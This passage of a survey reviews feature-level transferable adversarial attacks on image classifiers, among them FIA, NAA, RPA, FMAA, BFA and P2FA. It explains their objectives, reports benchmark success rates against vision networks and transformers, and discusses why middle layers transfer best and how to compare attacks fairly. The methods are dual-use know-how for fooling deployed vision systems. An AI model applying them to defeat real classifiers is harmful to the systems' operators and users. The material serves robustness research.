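The ImageNet gains extended to vision transformers, though success rates were lower overall. On ViT-B, for example, ILPD succeeded 20.42% of the time, compared with 13.76% for ILA++ and 4.42% for I-FGSM. ILPD also did much better than ILA in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark.

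It is harder to say how much of ILPD's lead comes from avoiding drift, because the methods differ in other ways. ILPD recomputes its direction at every step and uses the classification loss throughout, whereas ILA and ILA++ fix their direction before the second search and don't use the classification loss during it. The researchers also added random noise to the image at each ILPD step, to match competing methods that transform the image randomly, and this noise may explain part of the gain over I-FGSM. The VGG-19 test is better evidence about drift because it varies the direction directly, but it covers only one pair of closely matched networks.

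Li and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on gradients. As I-FGSM proceeds, the surrogate becomes confident in a wrong answer while the victim often does not, and the two networks' gradients point in increasingly different directions. ILPD computes its gradient from the shrunken change, where the surrogate's prediction is less wrong and so closer to the victim's. Across ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, ILPD kept the gradients better aligned than I-FGSM did, especially after the first 20 steps, and by step 100 its success rate was 4 points higher.

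The researchers suggest that ILA works in a similar way, because its fixed guide resembles the loss gradient at the original image's features. This explanation holds only if the guide is nearly parallel to the gradient. But the first attack can also change features that have little effect on the loss, and the guide includes those changes.

ILPD's results also depended less on the choice of layer. Splitting ResNet-50 at any of its first eleven positions gave an average success rate above 53% on ImageNet. Even a split after the first layer gave 53.12%, higher than any other attack in the main comparison. With that split, h does very little processing and g is almost the whole network, so ILPD can transfer well without acting on middle-layer features.

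## Attacks that weight features by importance

The attacks in this section get their direction from the classifier's gradients, which measure how much each feature matters to the decision. ILA instead finds its direction by running another attack first.

Attacks that weight features by importance try to disturb the features that most affect a classifier's output, on the assumption that other classifiers rely on them too. In a photograph of a mouse beside a lake, the features that respond to the mouse largely determine whether a classifier outputs "mouse", while those that respond to the water matter much less. An attack based on plain feature distance disturbs all of them equally, so it uses much of its perturbation budget on the lake.

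### FIA: weights from masked copies

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, FIA. It gives every feature at one middle layer a weight. An obvious choice is the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to that feature, which measures how fast the logit would rise if the feature increased. But when the researchers plotted these gradients for single photographs, the maps were noisy, with large values far from the object. They blamed quirks of the individual network, which learns to use any signal that helps it classify, even faint noise. FIA therefore averages the gradients over many damaged copies of the image:

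1. Make 30 copies of the original image and blank out randomly chosen pixels in each, 30% of them for attacks on ordinary networks.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the features at the chosen layer.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and divide the total by its length. The result, w, holds one weight per feature.
4. Starting from the original image, use MI-FGSM to search within the pixel budget for the image x′ with the lowest weighted sum of features.

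The last step solves

minimise w · h(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Masking destroys fine detail but leaves the object's shape and general texture. Gradients that depend on the object should therefore stay similar across masked copies of the image, while gradients that depend on noise should vary and partly cancel when averaged. Suppose one feature has gradients of 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9 on four copies, and another has gradients of 3, −3, 2 and −2. The first feature averages 2 and the second averages 0, although the second has the larger gradient on the first copy.

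The search lowers features with positive weights, which support the true class, and raises features with negative weights, which count against it. If the weights are (2, −1) and the original features are (3, 1), the weighted sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Moving the features to (1, 2) lowers the sum to 0. The table compares this change with two others of the same length.

| Features | Distance from (3, 1) | Weighted sum |
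|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), original | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 2.2 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 2.2 | 10 |

Plain feature distance doesn't distinguish between the three changes. FIA favors the first because, according to its weights, the second has no effect and the third strengthens the true class.

FIA and ILA differ only in where the guide comes from. Since h(x) doesn't change during the search, minimising w · h(x′) is the same as maximising −w · (h(x′) − h(x)), which is ILA's projection with −w as the guide. FIA also passes the deletion test for feature-level objectives, because the attacker fixes the weights before the search and doesn't need g during it.

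The researchers tested FIA on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They compared it with plain feature distance, which they call NRDM, and with FDA, which lowers features above the average activation and raises those below it. All three attacked the same layer. The table gives the average success rate on six other ordinary networks.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | Plain distance | FDA | FIA |
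|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7% | 43.9% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 87.3% |
| VGG-16 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 78.8% | 96.0% |

FIA's lead over MI-FGSM ranges from 37 points with Inception-v3 to 12 with VGG-16, where every attack already transfers well. The researchers suspect that larger networks make an attack more likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum. They report that FIA beats the best competing attacks, including some that transform the image, by an average of 9.5% on ordinary networks and 12.8% on adversarially trained ones.

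They also tested one version of the attack that used gradients from the unaltered image instead of the averaged ones, and another that used no weights. Both did much worse on every victim model, so most of the benefit depends on averaging over masked copies and not just on weighting.

Some of FIA's lead over MI-FGSM may come from altering the images rather than from targeting features. FIA computes 30 extra gradients on altered copies, and Wang and colleagues list averaging over many transformed images among the things that also help output attacks transfer. FIA's developers also chose the masking rate and the layer after comparing success rates on victim models, which a real attacker could not do. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, FIA's lead over MI-FGSM was far smaller.

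### NAA: attribution along a path

A gradient measures how a class score responds to a small change in a feature, which can be a poor guide to how much the feature contributes. Suppose the score rises with a feature h until h reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that the score is min(h, 1). If h is 3, the gradient is 0 and the feature gets no weight, although it accounts for the entire score. Masking may not solve this problem, called saturation, because if blanking out pixels lowers h to 2.1, the gradient is still 0.

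Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, raised saturation as an objection to FIA. Their attack, NAA, starts from a black image b and brightens it in a straight line until it becomes the photograph x. Along the way it tracks both the feature and the gradient. The attribution of feature j is

Aⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 for the black image to 1 for the photograph. The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the feature, and the second is how fast the feature changes along the path. The attributions of all the features in a layer sum to F(x) − F(b), which is close to F(x) if the network's output for the black image is near zero.

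In the example, suppose the feature grows steadily from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so it averages 1/3. Multiplying this average by the feature's total change of 3 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole score.

Computing the integral exactly would take a separate gradient for every feature at every point on the path, nearly a million per point by the researchers' estimate. They instead assumed that the two factors are uncorrelated along the path, which allows them to average each one separately:

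Aⱼ ≈ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(b)) · āⱼ

where āⱼ is the average gradient for feature j. This takes only one gradient per point, and the researchers used 30 points. The shortcut is exact in the example because the feature grows at a constant rate. In a deep network, features seldom do, and the approximate attributions no longer have to add up to the output.

During the attack, NAA replaces hⱼ(x) with hⱼ(x′) and minimises the total. In the main experiments, the researchers gave positive and negative attributions equal weight and applied no further transformation. The black image's features and the average gradients are fixed, so the only part of the total that can change is ā · h(x′). This is FIA's weighted sum. FIA averages gradients over copies with missing pixels, while NAA averages them over copies at different brightness levels. (Zhang and colleagues' implementation also follows SmoothGrad, a method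 that averages gradients over noisy copies, so noise may play a part too.)

Their tests used 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, with the same budget and number of steps as FIA's. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NAA's advantage over FIA was modest on ordinary networks and much larger on five adversarially trained ones:

| Victim | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 41.1% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
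| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 39.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 32.7% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
| Five adversarially trained networks, average | 16.6% | 39.4% | 51.4% |

FIA's settings may explain part of the 12-point gap in the last row. Wang, Guo and colleagues had reported an average of 43.8% for FIA against the same five networks. They used different images and masked only 10% of the pixels, the rate they recommend for such networks.

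Zhang and colleagues also tried different ways of weighting the attributions, and found that weighting features in proportion to their attribution worked best. Success fell when they made negative attributions count for more or less than positive ones. It also fell when they squared the attributions or applied an exponential, which concentrates the attack on the most important features, and when they took logarithms, which spreads it more evenly. Attacking only the few most important features would therefore probably work less well, even if those features dominate the decision. Setting many of the weights to zero also made the attack transfer less well in the regression tests of ILA's learned guide.

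### Random patches and feature momentum

FIA blanks out pixels independently, so it almost never hides a whole part of the object. At a masking rate of 30%, the chance of blanking every pixel in a given 10-by-10 square is 0.3¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The mouse's ear is speckled but still visible in every copy.

The Random Patch Attack (RPA), from *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* (2022), instead masks patches of various sizes in copies of the image. It averages the gradients over these copies and uses the averages as FIA's weights. Each copy hides some parts of the object, so a feature presumably gets a large weight only if it matters across many partial views. Compared with the best earlier attacks, RPA raised the average success rate by 2.9% on ordinary networks, 4.7% on defended ones and 4.6% on vision transformers. Its highest success rates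 in the three groups were 99.1%, 93.2% and 87.8%.

FIA, NAA and RPA all calculate their weights before the attack begins. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, argued that these weights become outdated, because the image and its features change at every step. Their attack, FMAA, updates the weights as it goes:

wₜ₊₁ = λ · wₜ + ḡₜ / ‖ḡₜ‖₁

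Here ḡₜ is the gradient at step t, averaged over 30 masked copies of the current image. The masking rate is 40% for the first step and 10% after that. The attack then takes one MI-FGSM step to lower the weighted sum and repeats the process. It therefore uses momentum to update both the weights and the pixels.

Ordinary momentum reduces the weight of old gradients over time or keeps it constant. FMAA sets λ to 1.1, so their weight grows with each update. By the tenth update, the first gradient, taken on the original image, counts about 2.4 times as much as the newest one. He et al. found that values of λ between 1.0 and 1.5 worked best, while λ = 0, which uses only the newest gradient, did worse.

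That result doesn't fit well with outdated weights being the main problem, since λ = 0 gives the most up-to-date weights possible. Another explanation is that FMAA averages over more images. Ten steps with 30 copies each supply 300 gradients, compared with FIA's 30.

The chain rule suggests why using only the newest gradient might hurt. If λ is 0 and there is no masking, the weights are the current gradient of the classification objective with respect to the features. Backpropagating them to the pixels gives the objective's gradient with respect to the image, which an output attack also follows. FIA is at the other extreme and never changes its weights. FMAA falls between the two, and it fails the deletion test because it needs g at every step.

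He et al. tested FMAA on the 1,000 images from the 2017 NIPS contest, again with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table shows the average success rate over eight other ordinary networks.

| Surrogate | FIA | FMAA |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 74.5% | 84.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 74.1% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| VGG-16 | 95.5% | 97.4% |

On five adversarially trained networks, FMAA's average gain over FIA ranged from 2.2 points with VGG-16 as the surrogate to 18.9 with Inception-ResNet-v2. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FMAA attacks an earlier layer than the one used in the FIA paper, which could account for some of its lead. But both papers use the same layer of Inception-ResNet-v2, and FMAA's lead on ordinary victim models is about as large with that surrogate as with Inception-v3.

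### BFA: separating shared features from the surrogate's own

A feature can be important to the surrogate but useless for transfer. For example, a faint texture that only the surrogate relies on will get a large gradient, even though changing it won't affect any other network. FIA reduces the weight of such features by averaging gradients over randomly masked copies of the image.

*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA), a more direct attempt to separate features specific to the surrogate ("white-box" features) from features that other networks are likely to share ("black-box" features). According to Wang and colleagues' survey, BFA computes its weights from the intermediate images that an I-FGSM attack produces on the surrogate. The weights play down white-box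 features and emphasise black-box ones.

I-FGSM overfits to its surrogate, which may be why its intermediate images are useful here. Once the attack has disturbed the features that only the surrogate relies on, the features that still support the true class are more likely to be ones that other networks use. Li, Guo and Chen's learned guide for ILA also uses such images.

BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat features with positive and negative weights differently. With the weights (2, −1), for example, an attack could emphasize lowering the first feature more or less than the weights alone would. NAA performed best when both signs counted equally, so BFA's gains may come more from its weights than from this change. The survey attributes BFA's high score in its benchmark to the separation of features, but the benchmark compares complete attacks, so it can't show which part of BFA was responsible.

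### P2FA and the one-step criticism

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that existing feature-level attacks take many steps in pixel space but are essentially equivalent to just one step in feature space, along the direction of feature importance.

The gradient of FIA's objective with respect to the features never changes, as with ILA's projection, so the attack tries to move the features in the same direction, −w, at every pixel step. For example, if w = (2, −1), ten steps might each change the features by (−0.2, 0.1). Together they would move the features from (3, 1) to (1, 2), as would one step of (−2, 1).

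This is a problem if importance changes during the move. Suppose that weights recalculated at the halfway point, (2, 1.5), would be (0.5, −2), because the first feature has lost most of its influence. FIA continues in its original direction, and the second half of its move lowers the new weighted sum by 1.5. A move of the same length in the best direction for the new weights would lower it by 2.3.

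P2FA takes its steps in feature space instead. It first changes the features several times, guided by their importance, and then looks for pixel changes that reproduce the altered features, a process called inversion. The result is still an ordinary adversarial image. Several feature steps can achieve more than a single long step only if their direction changes between steps, as it does in the example.

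The equivalence is only approximate, because a pixel attack can change features only by changing pixels, and the effect of pixels on features shifts as the image changes. Ten small pixel steps can follow those shifts better than one large step, even when the weights stay fixed, but they can't correct the weights. The criticism therefore applies most clearly to FIA, NAA and RPA. FMAA updates its weights during the attack, although it gives the oldest ones the most influence.

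After several feature steps, there may be no image within the pixel budget that has the altered features, in which case P2FA's inversion can only find an image whose features are close to them. Sabour and colleagues' attack also searched for an image with given features, but those features came from a real photograph, so at least one image was known to produce them.

Liu and colleagues report that P2FA transfers better than the best earlier attacks. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it also beats FIA, NAA, RPA and FMAA but does slightly worse than BFA, with an average success rate of about 69% compared with 71%. These scores are stronger evidence that P2FA is effective than that the one-step explanation is correct, because P2FA also changes how the attacker searches for pixels. BFA, which keeps a modified version of FIA's loss, does at least as well on average, so better weights may help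 as much as extra steps in feature space.

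## Explanations for transfer from middle layers

Feature-level attacks require choosing a layer as well as an objective, and a poor choice of layer can remove most of their advantage over ordinary attacks. The best layer usually comes before the end of the network. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this, which are hard to test separately because they could all be true.

### General and specific features

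The most common explanation is that different networks compute similar features in their early layers and then diverge. Early layers learn to detect edges, colours and textures, which are useful for almost any image task. Later layers combine these into more complex features, and networks can do this in different ways. In 2018, Huang and colleagues proposed that an attacker should therefore target the latest layer whose features other networks share.

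In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) suggest that networks may diverge because each first builds the features needed for its data, then processes them further to suit its own output. The best layer for transfer would be the one where the first kind of processing gives way to the second.

The main evidence comes from layer sweeps, in which researchers aim the same attack at each layer in turn and compare how well it transfers. Zhao and colleagues swept the stages of ResNet-50 with four attacks that each target a single layer. The attacks transferred best from conv3_x, a middle stage. They transferred much worse from the last stage, conv5_x, than from the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last stage may be too complex and too specific to the model, while the stages before conv3_x capture mostly colours and textures.

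Huang and colleagues also tested ILA on a smaller network, ResNet18. They targeted seven layers in turn, using I-FGSM to produce the guide, and measured the accuracy of three other CIFAR-10 networks on the altered images. Lower accuracy means better transfer.

| Layer attacked | SENet18 | DenseNet121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| Normalisation after it | 36.5% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
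| Stage 1 | 42.6% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Stage 2 | 34.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Stage 3 | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| Stage 4 | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
| Logits | 43.4% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| I-FGSM alone | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Attacking features at stage 3 beats I-FGSM by 17 to 23 points, while attacking them at stage 4 beats it by less than 3. The explanation predicts a sharp drop like this once features become specific to the surrogate, but it doesn't predict the weak result at stage 1, where attacks transfer worse than at the layers on either side.

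"Middle" is also a loose term. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks. Its conv3_x stage ends after the seventh, but Inkawhich and colleagues got their best results after the twelfth. Their best layer in VGG-19 was the 14th of 19. Their attacks were targeted, which may favour later layers.

In vision transformers, the best layer can be even later. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) tested attacks on the features of transformers trained without class labels. Transfer tended to rise with depth and dropped only at layer 11, the last one tested. Since these transformers never learned to output classes, the drop can't come from features adapting to class scores, but the last layer may still be specialised for the task they did learn.

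Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 convolutional networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar. Similarity between networks was highest in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again in some of the last. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if attacks transferred best from middle layers because networks share more features there than near the output.

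This is the best evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive. CKA compares how networks arrange a set of images, and an attack may move those images differently in each network. The rise at the end may also occur because many networks finish with the same kinds of layer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that language models can have high CKA but differ by another measure.

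Klause and Bunzel also looked for a link between how similar two networks are overall and how well attacks transfer between them, but found only weak and inconsistent correlations. A decision tree predicted the success of some attacks accurately, but those success rates varied by only about 3 percentage points, so guessing the average would also have come close. Their success rates are also surprisingly high. DeepFool, which hardly transferred in the ILA tests, succeeded 92% of the time in their tests.

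In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues still give the standard explanation, that the key to better transfer is attacking critical features that don't depend on the model. But their benchmark ranks attacks by success rate and doesn't measure whether models share the features that the attacks disturb.

### Room for a larger change

Another explanation depends only on the surrogate. Under the same limit on pixel changes, an attack may be able to change features much more at some layers than at others, and it should do best at a layer where it can enlarge the feature change.

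*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* measures this room with a "disturbance" value for each layer l:

disturbance = ‖hₗ(x″) − hₗ(x)‖₂ / ‖hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)‖₂

Here x′ is the first attack's image and x″ is ILA's. If the first attack changes a layer's features by a length of 5 and ILA changes them by 8, the disturbance is 8/5 = 1.6. The researchers ran ILA once for each target layer and plotted the disturbance each run caused across the network. The curve usually peaked at the targeted layer. In ResNet18, however, stage 3 was the last target layer to produce a peak. I-FGSM had probably already pushed the later features about as far as it could, because its loss depends directly on them.

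The researchers' rule is to attack the latest layer that still shows a peak, which an attacker can find without testing any victim model. For ResNet18, the rule gives stage 3, the best layer in the table. It works less well for GoogLeNet, where it gives the tenth of 13 candidate layers. With guides from I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, the fourth layer transferred best, but the tenth was at most 1.3 points behind. With a guide from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error, the tenth layer was up to 7.3 points worse than the best layer. The near-tie between GoogLeNet's fourth and tenth layers does not fit well with explanations that predict a single best depth.

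The reason the latest peak should be the best one is less clear. Huang and colleagues first suggested that the added feature change resembles random noise, which later layers dampen, so a change made later passes through fewer layers that can dampen it. Inkawhich and colleagues concluded instead that networks amplify changes made at early layers. Their early-layer attacks caused many errors in the victim models, but seldom the intended one.

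The tests with random guides showed that the direction of the change matters too, so room for change can't be the whole explanation. The 2019 ILA study adds two factors and tests each with an experiment.

The first factor is the quality of the guide. The researchers defined the "best transfer direction" as the image change that fools the most networks in a large collection. They estimated it with a change designed to fool all four of their test networks, and compared its effect on the features with that of I-FGSM. The angle between the two effects shrank with depth, so I-FGSM gives a better guide at later layers. When the researchers used the four-network change as the guide, ILA transferred better, especially from early layers. Some improvement was bound to follow because they had built the new guide using the test networks. The larger gains from early layers are stronger evidence that the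 guide's quality matters, since I-FGSM's guide was worst there.

The second factor is how flat the boundary between classes is at a given layer. ILA pushes features in one fixed direction, which works best if the boundary is nearly flat. The surrogate's boundary becomes flatter with depth because fewer non-linear steps remain, and it is exactly flat at the end. The researchers expect the boundary that most networks would agree on to stay somewhat curved. If so, ILA would follow the surrogate's boundary too closely at the last layers.

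To test this, they added three linear layers near the end of ResNet18 and compared versions with and without non-linear functions after those layers. ILA's transfer fell less steeply towards the end of the network in the version with them. This supports their account, but the non-linear functions also made ILA worse at earlier layers, so the test doesn't isolate what happens at the end.

Huang and colleagues aimed ILA at each of 256 channels in a single ResNet18 layer. Attacks on channels whose values varied more across the dataset transferred better to GoogLeNet. The researchers concluded that such channels are more likely to contain information that networks share. But a channel that varies a lot may also be easier for an attacker to change a lot, so the result fits both explanations.

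### Layers that separate classes

Inkawhich and colleagues measured what distinguishes the best layers. At each layer of DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, they trained small auxiliary classifiers, one for each of ten classes such as "goose" and "bulldog", to predict from that layer's features whether an image belonged to the class. They used the same classifiers to guide their targeted attack.

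The researchers first checked how closely each layer tracks the network's output. For 500 images, they compared the auxiliary classifiers' probabilities for the ten classes with the network's own, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Agreement was low in early layers and high in late ones. Attacks transferred best from the layers just before agreement rose sharply. The researchers take this as a sign that attacks on later layers overfit the surrogate's output.

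They also measured how well each layer separates the classes, by counting small attack steps. Suppose a photograph of a goose needs 5 steps before the auxiliary classifier for "goose" is 99.9% confident, and 25 steps before the one for "bulldog" is equally confident. The separability is the difference, 20, which they averaged over many images. DenseNet-121, the best surrogate of the three, generally had the most separable features. VGG-19, the worst surrogate, had much less separable features than the other two.

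Their third measurement, disruption, was how much the finished image raised the target class's probability at each layer of the surrogate and the victim. An output attack strongly disrupted the surrogate's last layers, but not necessarily the victim's. Attacks from the best layers caused high disruption throughout both networks. With DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 as the surrogate, disruption reached about 80% in the victim's most affected layer, compared with about 40% for VGG-19.

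The disruption result is partly circular, because a higher probability for the target class in the victim's last layers is nearly the same thing as success in a targeted attack. The high disruption in the victim's earlier layers is better evidence, because an attack could in principle succeed without it. The other two measurements are correlations across three networks, and agreement with the output rises with depth whether or not it affects transfer.

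Class separation seems to matter less in untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success. In untargeted attacks from DenseNet-121, using only feature distance, which ignores classes, worked slightly better than adding the auxiliary classifiers. The layers that were best for targeted attacks still performed well in these tests, so something about them helps even without class information.

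### Patterns that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) explains transfer through the training data. The paper uses "feature" for any function that turns an image into a number, whether or not it corresponds to a layer. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still does after the most damaging small change to the image. Photographs contain many useful but non-robust patterns that people don't notice. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same ones, so changing an image to reverse such a pattern can fool them all.

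Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a wrong class, and then relabelled it with that class. All images from the same original class got the same new label. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled, but a new network trained on it still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

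To connect this with transfer, the researchers trained five network designs on a similar set of images altered using ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these images. Shared patterns would produce this result, but it is a correlation across only five designs.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an adversarial example doesn't need to rely on patterns that other models share. He searched for images that fooled one ResNet18 into choosing a particular class while ten others still classified them correctly. These images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained ResNet18 only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD images transferred 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his images, the network trained on them got 2.5% of ordinary test images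 right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD images. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this strengthens their case, because the images that don't transfer are also the ones from which a new network learns nothing useful.

None of this explains why attacks on middle layers would transfer better. Both experiments used attacks on the output, and those attacks already exploited shared patterns. One would also have to assume that attacks on middle layers use more of the allowed pixel change on shared patterns. Neither study trained a network on images from a feature-level attack, which could have tested this.

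Adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on patterns that small changes can reverse. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that networks trained this way make better surrogates, though they should make poor ones if those patterns were the only source of transfer. The paper attributes this to the networks' reliance on features of whole objects, which many networks use, and supports the explanation with maps showing which pixels contribute most to a prediction. In Zhao and colleagues' results, an adversarially trained surrogate raised success on the vision transformer from 21.2% to 73.3% but lowered it slightly on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19.

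### Superposition and interaction

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a newer theory, based on the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. This requires the features to overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm in ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can exploit it. Suppose a feature overlaps with 40 others by 0.05 each. Activating each of the 40 by 0.5 adds 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1 to the first feature, though each contributes only 0.025.

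Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't control superposition in a full-sized ResNet18, so they tested only the effect of adversarial training there, which again appeared to reduce superposition. They list transfer among the things superposition could explain, but they measured vulnerability only within one network, so their results don't show why attacking one layer should transfer better than attacking another.

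Gu and colleagues describe a different explanation, based on interactions between parts of a perturbation. Two parts interact strongly if their combined effect differs a lot from the sum of their separate effects. Perturbations with weaker interactions tend to transfer better, and attacks with many steps tend to produce stronger interactions. A perturbation whose parts work only in combination may depend more on the details of one network. This explanation could apply to an attack on any layer, so it is a possible alternative to the idea that middle layers are special.

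### Telling the explanations apart

If generality determines the best layer, that layer should come earlier when the victim is less like the surrogate, because generality depends on both networks. If room or separability determines it, the best layer should be the same for every victim, because both depend only on the surrogate. In Huang and colleagues' sweep, stage 3 of ResNet18 was best against all three victims. Inkawhich and colleagues also found that a surrogate's best layer didn't depend on the victim. This favours explanations based on the surrogate alone. However, all these victims were convolutional networks, which may diverge from the surrogate at about the same depth, so transformer victims would be a harder test.

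The clearest experiment on what causes transfer is in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2021). Wiedeman and Wang first trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks' features at a late layer had a strong linear relationship, however far apart the networks' weights were. So late features aren't always specific to one model, at least in small networks of the same design.

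Wiedeman and Wang next trained pairs of networks with an extra penalty for correlated features at a hidden layer. Attacks transferred considerably less between these networks, although the effect shrank at larger perturbation budgets. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. They also built an image-reconstruction network with two paths that shared some of their layers. The fewer layers the paths shared, the more often at least one of them produced a correctly classified image under attack.

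The researchers varied how much the networks had in common, so these results are good evidence that shared features cause transfer. But their attacks, FGSM and PGD, target the output. Testing whether generality explains the middle-layer advantage would require changing how much two networks share at a particular depth and checking whether the best layer to attack moves.

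## The size of the advantage in untargeted attacks

On a vision transformer, the feature-level attack FIA is 41 percentage points ahead of an ordinary attack on the output in one benchmark, but 2 points behind in another. The two studies ran the attacks differently and compared FIA with different ordinary attacks, and both differences affect the result.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison gives every attack the same perturbation budget, but attacks with the same cap on each pixel can still change the whole image by different amounts. Zhao and colleagues measured the overall change with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls by about 3 decibels each time the squared change doubles. Under a cap of 16/255, PGD averaged 28.1 decibels and FIA 26.5, so FIA's squared change was roughly 1.4 times as large. MI-FGSM averaged 24.9 decibels, so its squared change was about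 twice PGD's, but it still transferred less well than FIA. A larger change therefore can't fully explain FIA's results.

The number of steps is harder to equalise because attacks converge at different speeds. Momentum attacks converge within about ten steps, while most others keep improving after that, so limiting every attack to ten steps favours momentum attacks. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps. In their own tests, they ran momentum attacks for 10 steps and the other attacks that work on one image at a time for 50.

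Many attacks also average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step, and the number of copies affects how the attacks compare. Diverse inputs (DI), which randomly resizes and pads the image, originally used one copy. Variance tuning (VT), a later attack that adds random noise, used 20. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the victim and 20 copies for each attack, DI succeeded 76.5% of the time and VT 68.6%. DI with one copy succeeded 65.4% of the time, so comparing the attacks at their original settings makes VT look better. Zhao and colleagues judged only half of the comparisons in earlier papers to be fair.

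Li, Guo and colleagues found the same problem when they built the TA-Bench benchmark for *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023). They compared VT and two other output attacks that average over altered copies of the image, each against a plain attack that used the same kind of alteration and the same number of gradients. The plain versions transferred better, so the benefit probably came from the copies and not from the ideas the attacks were named for.

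The number of gradients an attack computes roughly indicates how much compute it needs. FIA averages gradients over 30 masked copies of the image, but only once, before the attack starts. A 50-step FIA attack therefore needs 80 gradients, while DI with five copies per step needs 250. Each FIA step also takes less compute, because it involves only the layers up to the one FIA attacks.

The surrogate's weights matter too. "ResNet-50" names a design, and networks with that design can be trained differently, so two studies that both report a ResNet-50 surrogate can have attacked quite different networks. Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained image classifiers, now offers ResNet weights from a newer training recipe with stronger data augmentation. Wang and colleagues recommend these weights because they are more robust.

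How the images are prepared affects how realistic the test is. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image before classifying it, but many papers skip this step. When Li and colleagues included it, the victim models' average accuracy on I-FGSM images rose from 86.2% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the altered images as ordinary files before testing, since an attacker usually can't submit fractional pixel values.

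### Gains over PGD and over diverse inputs

Zhao and colleagues ran 23 attacks and a PGD baseline on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their convolutional networks classified correctly. The table shows success rates for some of the attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and perturbations capped at 16/255.

| Attack | Objective | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
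| PGD | output | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| MI-FGSM | output | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| DI, five copies | output | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| AA | plain feature distance | 61.8% | 64.1% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| ILA | feature, guided | 94.5% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 38.3% |
| NAA | feature, weighted | 96.7% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 55.0% |
| FIA | feature, weighted | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% |

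Compared with PGD, ILA gains 15 points on DenseNet-121 and 17 on the transformer, while FIA gains 18 and 41. A feature-level objective doesn't guarantee a gain, as AA's low score shows. Zhao and colleagues describe AA as pulling features towards those of images from other classes, so its score isn't direct evidence about attacks that only push features away from their starting point. TA-Bench includes such an attack, NRDM, which left the victims with an accuracy of 91.58% averaged over ten surrogates, the same as I-FGSM.

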